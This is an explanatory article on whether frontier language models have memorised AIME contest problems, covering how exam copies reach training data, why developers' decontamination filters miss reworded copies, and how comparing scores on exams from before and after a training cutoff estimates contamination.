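# Have frontier language models memorised AIME problems? The evidence and the tests

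## The exam, and what it means to have memorised a problem

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for US high-school students. In recent years it has also become a standard test of mathematical reasoning in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The most capable of these, usually called frontier models, now answer nearly every AIME problem correctly. But the problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on vast amounts of public text, so a model may have been trained on an exam before it is tested on it. A high score can therefore come from solving the problems, remembering them, or a mix of both.

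### The contest

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) has run the AIME since 1983 as the middle stage of a selection process. Students qualify through two easier contests, with invitations going to at least the top 2.5% of scorers on the AMC 10 and the top 5% on the AMC 12. *AIME*, a page by the training company Random Math, puts the number who qualify at roughly 3,000 a year. The top scorers on the AIME go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) or its junior counterpart, where they write proofs.

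An AIME paper has 15 problems and lasts three hours. Every answer is an integer from 000 to 999. The score is the number of correct answers, and MAA's manual for the 2008 contest rules out partial credit and penalties for wrong answers. Problems generally get harder through the paper. Even among invited students, the median score has historically been between four and six, according to Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), a leaderboard of model scores.

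The AIME has two versions each year. Most students take AIME I; AIME II is for those who cannot make the main date, and MAA disqualifies anyone who takes both. Together they provide 30 new problems a year for testing language models. Both now take place in February, and *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, gives the 2025 dates as 6 and 12 February.

Problems and worked solutions reach the web soon after the exam. Random Math hosts solutions for 2024, 2025 and 2026. The website Art of Problem Solving keeps a large collection of contest problems. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that they took the 2026 exam papers from there for MathArena, their platform for testing language models on mathematics.

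### From contest to benchmark

A benchmark is a set of questions on which researchers compare models. Two earlier mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (contest problems), largely stopped being informative once the best models scored close to 100%, which researchers call saturation. The AIME was an obvious next step. It is harder, it is free, a new edition arrives every year, and a short program can mark each answer by comparing two integers. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) already listed AIME 2024 among the most commonly used datasets and described it as close to saturation too.

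The usual measure is pass@1. The tester gives the model each problem several times, marks each attempt separately and reports the average share that are correct. Balunovic and colleagues use four attempts per problem, while Vals AI and SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) use eight. Repetition reduces the effect of chance variation between attempts, but each problem on a 30-problem exam is still worth 3.3 percentage points. Testing for memorisation also requires the results for each problem, because an average hides which ones the model solved. A score of 50% could come from solving the same 15 problems on every attempt or from solving all 30 on half the attempts.

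Scores rose quickly. On Vals AI's combined test of the 2024 and 2025 exams, two 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o got 12% and 14%, while o1, an early model trained to reason at length, got 71%. On the 2025 exam alone, Balunovic and colleagues measured 95.0% for GPT-5, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human participants. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking then reached 100% without tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports 99.79% but warns that contamination may have inflated the score.

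Frontier models saturated the 2026 exam within a few months. In June 2026, Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that Claude Opus 4.8 had taken the lead on MathArena's version with 100%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 99.17%, which is equivalent to one wrong answer in 120. Developers of other models still publish results on it. LLM Reference's *AIME 2026*, which collects these results, listed 97.7% for Reflection's Beam 1.0 in October and 97.1% for A.X K2 in November. But the exam is now of little use for comparing frontier models. Vals AI no longer runs its AIME test on new models, and Dekoninck and colleagues have retired theirs, with saturation and contamination among their reasons for dropping competition benchmarks. They still consider it useful for evaluating smaller models and measuring the effect of new research methods.

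### How a problem gets into a model

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, the developer runs the model over web pages, books and code, and adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. If one of those pages contains a worked AIME solution, the adjustment also makes that solution, including its final integer, slightly more probable.

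In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a rule or judge scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For AIME-style problems, the rule can simply check the final integer against the known answer, which makes them convenient practice material. The model doesn't need to see the answer, but the rewards still carry information about it.

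A model's training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, nothing newly published is in its training data. It can be well before the release date. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, but Anthropic gives May 2025 as the end of its public web data. The 2025 exam therefore took place about three months before the cutoff, and the 2026 exam took place after it. That date covers only the web data. Anthropic also trained the model on material from contractors, data-labelling services and consenting users, and outsiders can't check what was in it.

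A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. A model does only a fixed amount of computation for each token. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can carry out calculations too long for a single step by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. This has a large effect on AIME scores. On Vals AI's test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95% with extended thinking on, using nearly 18,000 tokens per problem, and 77% with it off. It still used about 1,300 tokens with extended thinking off, so the 77% reflects short reasoning rather than no reasoning.

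### What counts as memorising

The first problem on the 2025 AIME I is to find the sum of all bases *b* greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base *b*, 17 means *b* + 7 and 97 means 9*b* + 7. Since 9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56, *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7 exactly when it divides 56. Because *b* is greater than 9, *b* + 7 must be 28 or 56, so *b* is 21 or 49, and the answer is 70.

Exposure means that a model's training data included the problem, its solution or its answer. Contamination is exposure to test problems that can raise a model's score on that test. Balunovic and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include cases where a developer uses benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model. That practice can inflate a score without causing the model to memorise any particular problem.

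A model has memorised a problem if it has stored something specific to that problem which it can use without working the problem out. In verbatim recall, the model can reproduce the text of the problem or of a published solution. In answer recall, it has stored the answer, here 70, and produces it when given the problem. Either can occur without the other, because many pages print a problem without its answer, and a model can link an answer to the gist of a problem whose exact wording it cannot reproduce.

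Nwadike and colleagues define memorisation more strictly, as near-exact reproduction of a token sequence that typically survives only small changes to the wording. This definition fits verbatim recall better than answer recall, because a model that has associated 70 with the idea of the problem may still output 70 when every sentence is rewritten. AIME scores depend only on the final integer, so the broader definition is the one that matters for interpreting them.

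Now suppose that the base problem appeared once in a model's training data, among trillions of tokens of other text, and the model retained nothing from it. The model was exposed to the problem but has not memorised it. It has to do the algebra, so a correct answer is as good evidence of ability as one from a model that was never trained on the problem. A search through the training data would still flag the problem.

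A model that has memorised only the answer cannot continue the problem from its opening words, so a test for verbatim recall does not detect the memorisation. When asked to solve the problem, the model still answers 70, perhaps after several lines of plausible algebra. Readers cannot tell from the written reasoning whether the model derived the number or had memorised it and wrote towards it.

A near-duplicate differs from the test problem in wording or numbers but has the same method of solution. For example, if 17 and 97 are replaced by 18 and 98, the condition becomes that *b* + 8 divides 64, so *b* is 24 or 56 and the answer is 80. A model that practised on this version may have learned to subtract a multiple of the divisor and look at what remains. If it then uses this method to get 70 on the real exam problem, it has not memorised that problem, because it has stored nothing specific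 to it. Its score may still overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

How seriously to take this is open to argument. Students prepare for contests with practice problems, and few people would call that cheating. Nwadike and colleagues take a stricter view, pointing out that a model that has seen three problems of some type may have to reason through the fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 may complete the next by following a familiar pattern. They also hold that near-duplicates of test items in the training data reduce the evaluation to memorisation. That seems too strong as a general rule, because a model that had only memorised the practice version would wrongly answer 80 on the exam. The worry about patterns is harder to dismiss, because a model may rely on them to varying degrees, and a single correct answer doesn't show how much it did.

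Real cases are rarely as clear as these. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a study of how much computation models use at different settings, describes one that looks like answer recall. A Claude Sonnet model on its low-effort setting answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly in about 10 tokens each, too few to contain any hidden reasoning. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 exam. Stored answers would explain the difference, but the paper calls the pattern only "retrieval-like". The comparison uses just two pairs of problems, matched only by their position in the exam, and some early problems in an AIME are short enough that a strong model might solve them without writing out any steps.

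### Hard to guess, cheap to store

Lucky guesses add very little to a score on this exam. A uniform random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so a model guessing on all 30 of a year's problems would get 0.03 correct on average. It would have about a 3% chance of getting at least one right, and about a 1 in 2,300 chance of getting two or more. On a 30-question test with four options per question, guessing would get seven or eight right on average. Art of Problem Solving's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination* describes guessing as "almost futile".

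The one-in-1,000 chance applies to blind guesses, but a solver who has made some progress can often rule out most of the thousand candidates. In the base problem, anyone who reaches "*b* + 7 divides 56" has only a few possible sums left. A guess after partial reasoning can therefore have a much better chance of being right, even without any memory of the problem.

The AIME's answer format makes answers hard to guess but also very easy to memorise. Specifying one of 1,000 equally likely integers takes log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. The 30 answers for a year therefore take about 300 bits, which is 90 digits, or fewer than 40 bytes. (If some answers are likelier than others, the true figure is a little lower.) A model must also recognise which problem each answer belongs to, but AIME problems tend to be distinctive, and a phrase or an unusual pair of numbers may be enough of a cue. Storing these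 cues and answers takes a trivial share of the capacity of a network with billions of parameters.

Each AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a candidate can get full marks by remembering about ten bits per problem. On the USAMO, the next contest in the sequence, a candidate who remembered only a final result would still have to supply the whole argument, because the contest asks for proofs of six problems over two days and nine hours.

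## How AIME problems get into training data, and why filters miss them

Copies of AIME problems spread well beyond the sites that publish the full papers with solutions. Students discuss single problems on forums, and teachers reuse good ones with the wording or numbers changed. A developer that collects web pages broadly will pick up some of this material unless it takes steps to remove it. Anthropic collected public web data up to May 2025 for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so copies of the 2025 exam could have ended up in their training sets.

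### Datasets and model-written solutions

Some copies arrive in bulk, through public training datasets of contest problems that researchers compile and others filter, merge and republish under new names. One of these, NuminaMath, held about 860,000 competition problems with solutions in its 2024 version. A later version, NuminaMath 1.5, has subsets derived from the AMC and the AIME. *Seirênes* (2026), a paper on training models to withstand misleading hints, reports that NuminaMath 1.5 was a source for its training problems, by way of two other collections, OpenR1-Math and DAPO-Math-17K. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, who wrote the paper, conclude that they cannot fully exclude some overlap with the 2024 AIME.

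A problem in such a pool can play a much bigger part in training than one on a web page, which a model may process only once. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning for 200 rounds of 256 problems each. They built a pool of 6,853 problems for one of their models, so each problem would have come up about seven times on average, and the model made at least eight attempts each time. The method skips problems that the model has already mastered, so a hard one could come up more often. The model could therefore make dozens of marked attempts at a single AIME problem left in the pool.

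Language models also produce new copies. Balunovic and colleagues test models on MathArena within hours or days of a contest, before developers have time to train on the problems, and then publish every response. For AIME 2025, some 50 models attempted each of the 30 problems four times, producing about 6,000 worked answers, roughly two-thirds of them correct. Readers can use these to check the platform's results, but a crawler that collects them for a later model also collects the answers to the exam, in thousands of different wordings.

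Developers also deliberately train models on machine-written text. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the training material for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and for Claude Sonnet 5, all released in June 2026. If the model that writes the text has memorised an AIME solution, a reworded version could end up in the new model's training data. This could happen even when the new model's web data ends before the exam, because the model writing the text may have a later cutoff.

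### Problems that were online before the exam

These routes all start from the exam itself, but a similar problem may already be on the web before the exam takes place. MathArena's design assumes that this is rare because contest organisers check new problems for originality. Balunovic and colleagues tested this assumption by searching for similar problems with DeepResearch, OpenAI's web-searching agent. They list 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems as available online in similar form, compared with 1 of the 30 from the February 2025 HMMT, a harder contest named after Harvard and MIT.

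The first problem on the list is about the bases in which 17 divides 97. Balunovic and colleagues link to a question on Quora, a general question-and-answer site, which asks in what bases *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7. This is the AIME problem after its first step, which is to write the two numbers in terms of *b*. Anyone who has read a good answer to it already has the solutions 1, 7, 21 and 49. To get the AIME answer, they only have to discard 1 and 7, which are too small to be bases with a digit 9, and add the other two.

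The Quora question matches the AIME problem so closely that it may be a reworded copy, written by someone working on the problem after the exam. The list gives no posting dates, so it doesn't show which came first. The order makes little difference for a model trained on web pages from both before and after the exam. But if the Quora question came first, a model whose training cutoff falls before the exam could have practised on a version of a problem it is supposed never to have seen.

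The comparison between the two contests is also weakened because more people may have looked for AIME matches than for HMMT matches. Balunovic and colleagues credit two of the eight AIME matches to a tip from the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, and without those two the count is six against one. Deciding which problems are "similar" also takes judgement, and a page's existence doesn't show that any developer trained on it.

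The eight matches are mostly easier problems, and Balunovic and colleagues judge that they do not affect the overall results. The matches are problems 1, 3, 5, 6 and 10 of AIME I and problems 2, 7 and 10 of AIME II, so none comes from the last five of either paper, where the hardest problems usually are. Frontier models at the time could solve most of the early problems anyway. But a weaker model scores mainly on early problems, so eight familiar ones could noticeably raise its score.

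### Three filters and one reworded problem

Developers try to remove test material from their data before training, which they call decontamination. Anthropic described its procedure in the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's published account of the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic used three filters, each aimed at a different kind of copy of test material.

1. **Exact matching.** Anthropic scanned the training data for text identical to its test questions and answers, and removed any document with five or more exact question-answer pairs.
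2. **Approximate matching.** For longer tests, it split training documents and tests into every possible sequence of 20 consecutive tokens. It dropped documents in which more than 40% of these sequences overlapped with a test.
3. **Canary strings.** Some test authors put a distinctive string of arbitrary characters in their files to flag them as test material. Anthropic dropped documents containing either of two well-known strings of this kind, and in some cases whole collections of associated documents.

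Suppose the training data includes a page with the Quora version of the base problem, followed by a short answer: *b* + 7 must divide 56, so the only bases above 9 that work are 21 and 49, and their sum is 70.

Exact matching misses this page because the question is worded differently, but it would probably miss a faithful copy too. A forum thread about one problem contains at most one question-answer pair, and the filter needs five. A page with the whole exam has 15 problems, but each pair has to match the developer's test file character for character. One source may write the base as a subscript in mathematical markup and another in plain text. One may give the answer as 070, in the exam's three-digit style, and another as 70. Some sites put the problems and answers on separate pages, so there are no pairs to find. Anthropic describes this filter as effective for multiple-choice tests and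 gives formatting differences as a reason test documents go undetected.

Approximate matching tolerates some differences, but fewer than the 40% threshold suggests. If the original problem is 30 tokens long, for example, it contains eleven sequences of 20 tokens (1 to 20, 2 to 21, and so on up to 11 to 30). All eleven include tokens 11 to 20, so changing one token in that stretch brings the overlap to zero. Longer problems need more changes, but changing one in every 20 tokens is enough, and the Quora version changes far more than that.

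The filter can miss even a word-for-word copy if enough other text surrounds it. In a forum thread of 2,000 tokens, the problem's eleven sequences make up about 0.6% of the thread. Anthropic does not say whether the 40% is a share of the training document or of the test. If it is a share of the test, and the test is the whole exam, a page with one problem out of 30 still covers only about 3% of it. The filter would catch the copy only if Anthropic compared each problem separately and measured the overlap as a share of that problem, and it would still miss the reworded version.

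A canary string works only if the author of the test includes it, everyone who copies the test keeps it, and the developer searches for it. MAA writes the AIME for students and does not put canary strings in it. A benchmark team could add one to its own copy of the problems, but the string would still be missing when a student retypes a problem from the exam paper.

Stricter settings would catch more copies but would also remove useful material. If a single matching pair were enough to remove a document, the developer would lose long pages of good mathematics because of one quoted problem. To remove the Quora question, a filter would have to detect that two differently worded texts pose the same problem. A language model could do that, but running it over a whole training set would be expensive. The developer would still have to decide which similar problems to remove, since "which *b* make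 *b* + 7 divide 9*b* + 7" is also a standard kind of divisibility exercise, and a model should be able to learn from such exercises.

### What Anthropic found in its own data

After running the filters, Anthropic staff searched the remaining data by hand, using text queries based on descriptions of the tests, their questions and their answers, and trying various fragments and rearrangements. They found little for many tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions across many subjects. Some of the model's answers to AIME problems, however, had already looked suspicious, including one in which a faulty derivation ended in the correct integer. The investigation found that rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-generated answers had stayed in the training data despite targeted efforts to remove them.

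This is strong evidence of exposure. Only the developer can search the full training data of a closed model, and Anthropic had no commercial reason to report a finding that casts doubt on its own scores. But Anthropic does not say how many documents it found or which problems were affected, so outsiders cannot recalculate the score without those problems or check whether the model did better on them than on the rest. Anthropic asks people who write or use public tests to attach canary strings to the tests and to models' answers. Strings on the answers would help with material like MathArena's published responses, as long as people who repost them keep the string.

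The finding also lies behind Anthropic's warning that contamination may have inflated Claude Opus 4.6's 99.79% on AIME 2025, for which the company refers readers to the Opus 4.5 card. Anthropic describes the same decontamination steps for both models, so the same kinds of document may well have been in the training data of Opus 4.6 too. (The Opus 4.6 card says that the score is an average over five trials. One error in five runs of 30 problems would give 99.33%, however, and 99.79% corresponds to one error in 480 attempts.)

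Anthropic's warning does not include an estimate of the inflation, and testers cannot work one out from the score alone. If a model solves half the problems, they can check whether it did better on the ones that leaked, but a model that solves almost all of them leaves too few failures for that comparison. Opus 4.6 might have scored nearly as well with clean data, or it might have missed several more problems.

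By June 2026, Anthropic had moved to other tests. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has sections on the 2026 USAMO and on ArXivMath, but none on the AIME. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, published the same month, Anthropic calls the AIME saturated and explains how the newer tests avoid contamination. The USAMO took place on 21 and 22 March 2026, after Anthropic had collected "almost all" of Sonnet 5's pretraining data, and the company is confident there was no contamination. Sonnet 5 scored 79.5% on it. ArXivMath is a MathArena test with questions drawn from the abstracts of new research papers. Anthropic used only the 81 problems from April and May 2026, and Sonnet 5 got 65.7% of them right without tools.

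In both cases Anthropic relies on the date of the problems rather than on filters. This guards against copies of the test, however they are worded, but not against earlier problems of the same kind. For the USAMO, "almost all" also leaves a small gap.

Another approach is to leave the test unchanged and look for signs of memorisation in the model's answers. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's card for the Claude Mythos Preview model, describes such a check for programming tasks. A Claude model compares each piece of code with the reference solution and estimates the probability that the code was memorised. It gives weight to copied comments and other distinctive details, and discounts overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. An AIME answer would provide very little evidence for this kind of check, because everyone who solves the problem produces the same integer.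 The written reasoning could still provide evidence of memorisation if it repeated the wording of a known solution.

### A low score despite possible exposure

None of this shows how much a model has retained. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out in September 2024, seven months after that year's AIME, so its training data may have included the exam. Zhang and colleagues gave it each problem 32 times, and it averaged 10.2% accuracy, or about three problems out of 30. They argue that any overlap between the exam and the training data had not led the model to reliably memorise complete solutions.

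That conclusion is reasonable, but it applies only to complete solutions and to the exam as a whole. The same model scored 5.5% on the 2025 exam and 5.3% on the 2026 exam, both of which took place after its release. Those scores are about five points below its 2024 score, a difference of one and a half problems. One or two memorised answers could explain the gap, as could a slightly easier exam in 2024. The low average rules out the possibility that the model remembers most of the answers, but it could still remember a few.

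The 10.2% was also measured before the extra training by Zhang and colleagues, so it doesn't reflect any effect of AIME problems in their own pool. After that training, the model scored 22.8% on the 2024 exam, a gain of 12.6 points, and 17.8% on the 2026 exam, a gain of 12.5. The pool may have contained problems from 2024, but its two source collections date from early 2025, a year before the 2026 exam. The similar gains are some evidence that the model did not memorise many of the 2024 answers during this training, since that should have raised its 2024 score by more.

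## Comparing scores on exams from before and after the training cutoff

The most direct test for memorisation is to compare a model's accuracy on problems published before its training cutoff with its accuracy on similar problems published afterwards. In one small example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy dropped from 10.2% on the 2024 exam to about 5% on the two later ones. Anyone who can send the model questions can run this test, because it requires no access to the training data or the model's internal workings.

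### The argument

The test relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The two exams are equally hard.
2. Only the older exam could have been in the model's training data.
3. Nothing else that affects the score differs between the two exams.
4. The model scores higher on the older exam.

If all four are true, exposure to the older exam raised the model's score on it. The size of the effect is the before/after gap:

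*before/after gap = accuracy on problems published before the cutoff − accuracy on comparable problems published after it*

A model that gets 80% on the older exam and 70% on the newer one has a gap of 10 percentage points, or three problems out of 30. It has probably memorised more than three answers, because a memorised answer raises the score only on a problem the model would otherwise have got wrong. Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of the problems unaided and has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the older exam, spread evenly over easy and hard problems. It scores *a* on the newer exam and *a* + *m*(1 − *a*) on the older one, so the gap is *m*(1 − *a*). If *a* is 0.7 and the gap is 0.1, *m* is one third, or ten answers. A model that can solve nearly every problem unaided would show almost no gap even if it had memorised the whole older exam.

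The AIME suits this comparison better than most tests because every year's exam has the same length, format and scoring. The tester can also use the same prompt, number of attempts and token limit for both exams. Difficulty is harder to keep constant, because the MAA can't make two exams exactly alike.

The cutoff date keeps the newer exam out of the training data, apart from any problems that were already online in an earlier version, but it doesn't show that the training data included the older exam. The overlap can differ greatly between exam years. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) checks AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 for overlap with its own training and validation data, most of which comes from DAPO, a public collection of practice problems. The check removes 28 of the 30 problems from 2022 and 26 of the 30 from 2023, but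 none of the 30 from 2024 or the 30 from 2025.

A model whose contest training problems all came from DAPO could therefore have trained on nearly all of the 2022 exam and none of the 2024 exam. Comparing its 2024 and 2025 scores would reveal only what it had picked up elsewhere, such as from web pages in pretraining. It would be better to compare 2025 with 2022 or 2023.

### Earlier tests on programming and school arithmetic

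Researchers made this kind of comparison on other material before applying it to the AIME. In *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues tested early versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with a cutoff of September 2021, on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and Project Euler, a site for mathematical puzzles usually solved by writing code. Both sites had published problems for years before the cutoff and continued afterwards.

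Roberts and colleagues counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, as a rough measure of how many copies may have been in the training data. They then used a regression to relate the models' success on a problem to this count and to the problem's difficulty, and checked whether the relationship changed at the cutoff. The models did better on older problems that were mentioned more often on GitHub. This association disappeared for problems released after the cutoff, although harder problems still had lower success rates.

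That pattern is stronger evidence of memorisation than a simple gap in scores. If much-copied problems were just easier for models in a way the difficulty ratings missed, the association should have continued after the cutoff. The analysis would be hard to repeat on the AIME, however, because each year's exams have only 30 problems and all of them are widely copied online.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) controlled for difficulty by commissioning a new test, GSM1k, modelled on the GSM8K benchmark of school word problems. They checked that the two tests matched on human success rates, the number of steps in a solution and the size of the answers. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size. The drop tended to be larger for models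 that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems, as would be expected if they had partly memorised them. But the frontier models of the time showed little sign of overfitting, which here means doing better on the familiar test than on new problems of the same kind.

Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so their results are little evidence of how much current models have memorised. The designs are still useful, but AIME has no equivalent of GSM1k, which was written to match an existing benchmark. Nobody writes a new version of the 2024 AIME to match the original, so testers have to compare it with another year's exam and correct for any difference in difficulty.

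### AIME 2024 against AIME 2025

Balunovic and colleagues make this correction using students' results on the exams. If students as a group are about equally strong in both years, a change in their scores reflects a change in the exam's difficulty. The method has three steps for each model.

1. Take the model's score on the 2025 exam and find the human quantile that matches it, that is, the share of students who scored below that level.
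2. Find the score that students at the same quantile got in 2024. This is the score to expect from the model on the 2024 exam if it had no special advantage there.
3. Subtract the expected score from the model's actual 2024 score, and treat any excess as suspected inflation.

In symbols, let *A*₂₀₂₄ and *A*₂₀₂₅ be the model's two scores, *F*₂₀₂₅(*s*) the share of students who scored below *s* in 2025, and *Q*₂₀₂₄(*u*) the score at quantile *u* in 2024. Then:

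*excess = A₂₀₂₄ − Q₂₀₂₄(F₂₀₂₅(A₂₀₂₅))*

Balunovic and colleagues plot each model's 2025 score on the horizontal axis and its 2024 score on the vertical axis. A dotted line shows the human quantiles, and a model's excess is its height above the line.

DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a good example because it came out in January 2025, a few weeks before that year's exam. Balunovic and colleagues measured its score on AIME 2025 at 70.0%. *PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a paper introducing a set of original physics problems, lists its score on AIME 2024 as 79.8%. The AIME 2025 score is 9.8 points lower, a difference of about three problems out of 30.

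The excess depends on how students at the same level did in 2024. Balunovic and colleagues plot the human line but don't give its values, so the 2024 student scores used here are hypothetical. If students who matched R1's 70% in 2025 also got 70% in 2024, the excess is 9.8 points. It falls to 4.8 if the 2024 exam was easier and they got 75%, and rises to 14.8 if it was harder and they got 65%. It disappears if they solved about one and a half more of the 15 problems in 2024 than in 2025.

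R1's two scores come from different research groups, so differences in how they ran the model could also explain some of the gap. Vals AI ran both exams and reports a combined 73.96% for R1. Given R1's 70.0% on the 2025 exam, that implies about 78% on the 2024 exam, close to the figure in *PHYBench*. This agreement may be partly luck, because the same subtraction for OpenAI's o1 implies 61% for 2024, compared with the 81.7% that Balunovic and colleagues measured for 2025. That 20-point deficit on the older exam is more likely due to different settings than to the exams themselves. The comparison is much safer when one team runs both exams in the same way.

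Balunovic and colleagues found that most models were 10 to 20 points above the human line on the AIME, and they conclude that most leading models' 2024 scores are contaminated. The outlier is QwQ-32B-Preview, an experimental reasoning model from Alibaba, with an excess of about 40 points. The model got 33.3% on the 2025 exam. If the two exams were equally hard, an excess of 40 points would mean that it had memorised about 60% of the 2024 answers, by the formula above. (An early version of the paper gives the excess as nearly 60%. Taken as percentage points, that would put the model's 2024 score above 90% unless students found the 2024 exam much harder, which is difficult to believe of a model that solved a third of the next year's problems.)

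Balunovic and colleagues ran the same comparison on the 2024 and 2025 editions of HMMT, the Harvard–MIT contest, and found much smaller discrepancies. They suggest that HMMT is less prominent and so less likely to be in training datasets. The smaller discrepancies are the best support for their reading of the AIME results, because if 2025 problems were harder for models for some general reason, scores should have dropped by a similar amount on the newer HMMT.

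The comparison still can't separate memorisation from other causes of inflated scores, such as a developer choosing between versions of a model by how well they did on AIME 2024. Part of the excess could also be due to chance, or to differences between what students and models find difficult.

### How much of the score carries over to a new exam

An excess of 10 to 20 points is large enough to change the order of models on a leaderboard, but small compared with the better models' scores on the new exam. The table gives results from Balunovic and colleagues for five models released before the 2025 contests.

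| | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 5.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 33.3% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 41.7% |
| o1 (medium effort) | 81.7% | 48.3% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Top 1% of human participants | 84.4% | 66.8% |

None of these models could have memorised the 2025 exams, yet their AIME scores range from 11.7% to 86.7%. Something other than memorisation must therefore explain the 70-point difference between GPT-4o and o1, and training to reason at length is the obvious candidate. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, six days before AIME I, and it did slightly better than the top 1% of participants on both contests.

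Balunovic and colleagues report that models rank in almost the same order on AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, with a rank correlation above 97%. That would be surprising if familiarity with a few AIME problems had decided the AIME scores.

Scores on AIME 2024 were probably too high for most models, but the stronger models could still solve most AIME problems they had never seen. R1 scored 70.0% on the new exam, nearly nine-tenths of its score on the older one, whereas for QwQ-32B-Preview an excess of 40 points would be larger than its entire score on the new exam. No one could have predicted from the 2024 scores alone how differently the two models would do a year later.

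### The 2026 exams

The 2025 exam was the fresh one in this comparison, but it is no longer fresh for models trained since then. Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* lists a score of 99.0% for GPT-5.2, which came out ten months after the exam. Testing such a model on unseen problems requires the 2026 exam, and a model with a cutoff after February 2026 has no fresh AIME until 2027.

By 2026 the best models had almost no room left to improve on the AIME or HMMT. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both. A year earlier, GPT-5 led on the AIME with 95.0% but scored only 88.3% on HMMT. GPT-5.5's result is weaker evidence about unseen problems than the 2025 results in the table, because OpenAI published the model's system card in April 2026, two months after the contests.

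Claude Opus 4.6 is a more informative case, because its training cutoff falls between the 2025 and 2026 exams. Dekoninck and colleagues reproduced a nearly perfect score for the model on AIME 2026, much like the 99.79% that Anthropic reported for AIME 2025, so there is hardly any gap. Opus 4.6 therefore probably didn't depend on memorised answers for much of its 2025 score. It may still have memorised some, because the gap would be small either way for a model this strong.

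The USAMO, the proof contest that follows the AIME, is harder and so leaves more room for scores to differ. Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were both released in February 2026, before that year's exam. Dekoninck and colleagues gave Gemini 74.4% and Opus 4.6 47.0%, whereas the best model released before the 2025 USAMO had scored just under 5% on that exam. Opus 4.6 can evidently solve new problems, but its near-perfect AIME score is a poor guide to how well it writes proofs.

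Dekoninck and colleagues now apply the before/after comparison to ArXivMath and their other research-level tests. They find that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are almost always very consistent, and they take this as a sign that their precautions work. The result is reassuring but not very surprising, because they retire each monthly edition of ArXivMath after three months and a model's training data often ends well before its release. The model may not have seen the "before" editions either. Comparing scores around the release date can therefore miss memorisation that comparing them around the training cutoff would detect.

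### Why a near-perfect score is weak evidence

Some researchers have suspected memorisation because of a high score on a single exam. Qiu and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 100% on AIME 2024 and averaged above 99% over 16 runs. With 30 problems per run, that average means at most four wrong answers in 480. They write that these scores raise the concern that the model memorised parts of the dataset.

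Either memorisation or the ability to solve the problems would explain the result. A score is good evidence of memorisation only if it is much more likely from a model that has memorised the exam than from one that hasn't. Suppose a model that has memorised the exam would average above 99% nine times out of ten, and a model with the same training except for this exam would do so six times out of ten. The score then multiplies the odds of memorisation by only 1.5. If the second model would do so only one time in a hundred, the score multiplies the odds by 90.

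The inference was therefore more reasonable in 2025 than it would be now. The highest AIME 2025 score that Balunovic and colleagues measured was GPT-5's 95.0%, so an average above 99% on any AIME was unusual. Since then, Opus 4.6 has come close to full marks on an exam from after its cutoff. The consistency across 16 runs adds little support, because a model would give the same correct answer each time whether it reliably solved the problem or remembered the answer.

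Qiu and colleagues also refer to an experiment in which they put a deliberate mistake into a partly worked physics solution and asked models to continue it. Some models continued without detecting the mistake, which is a weakness, but the experiment did not use AIME problems, and the seven models tested did not include Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger model in the same family, did fairly well, with accuracy between 78% and 100% across the six kinds of mistake.

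A near-perfect score is much more suspicious when the model scores far lower on a newer exam. Balunovic and colleagues measured 70.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on AIME 2025, at least 28 points below its average of more than 99% on AIME 2024. A model that solves about 71% of new problems would be very unlikely to average above 99% on an equally hard exam without some advantage on it.

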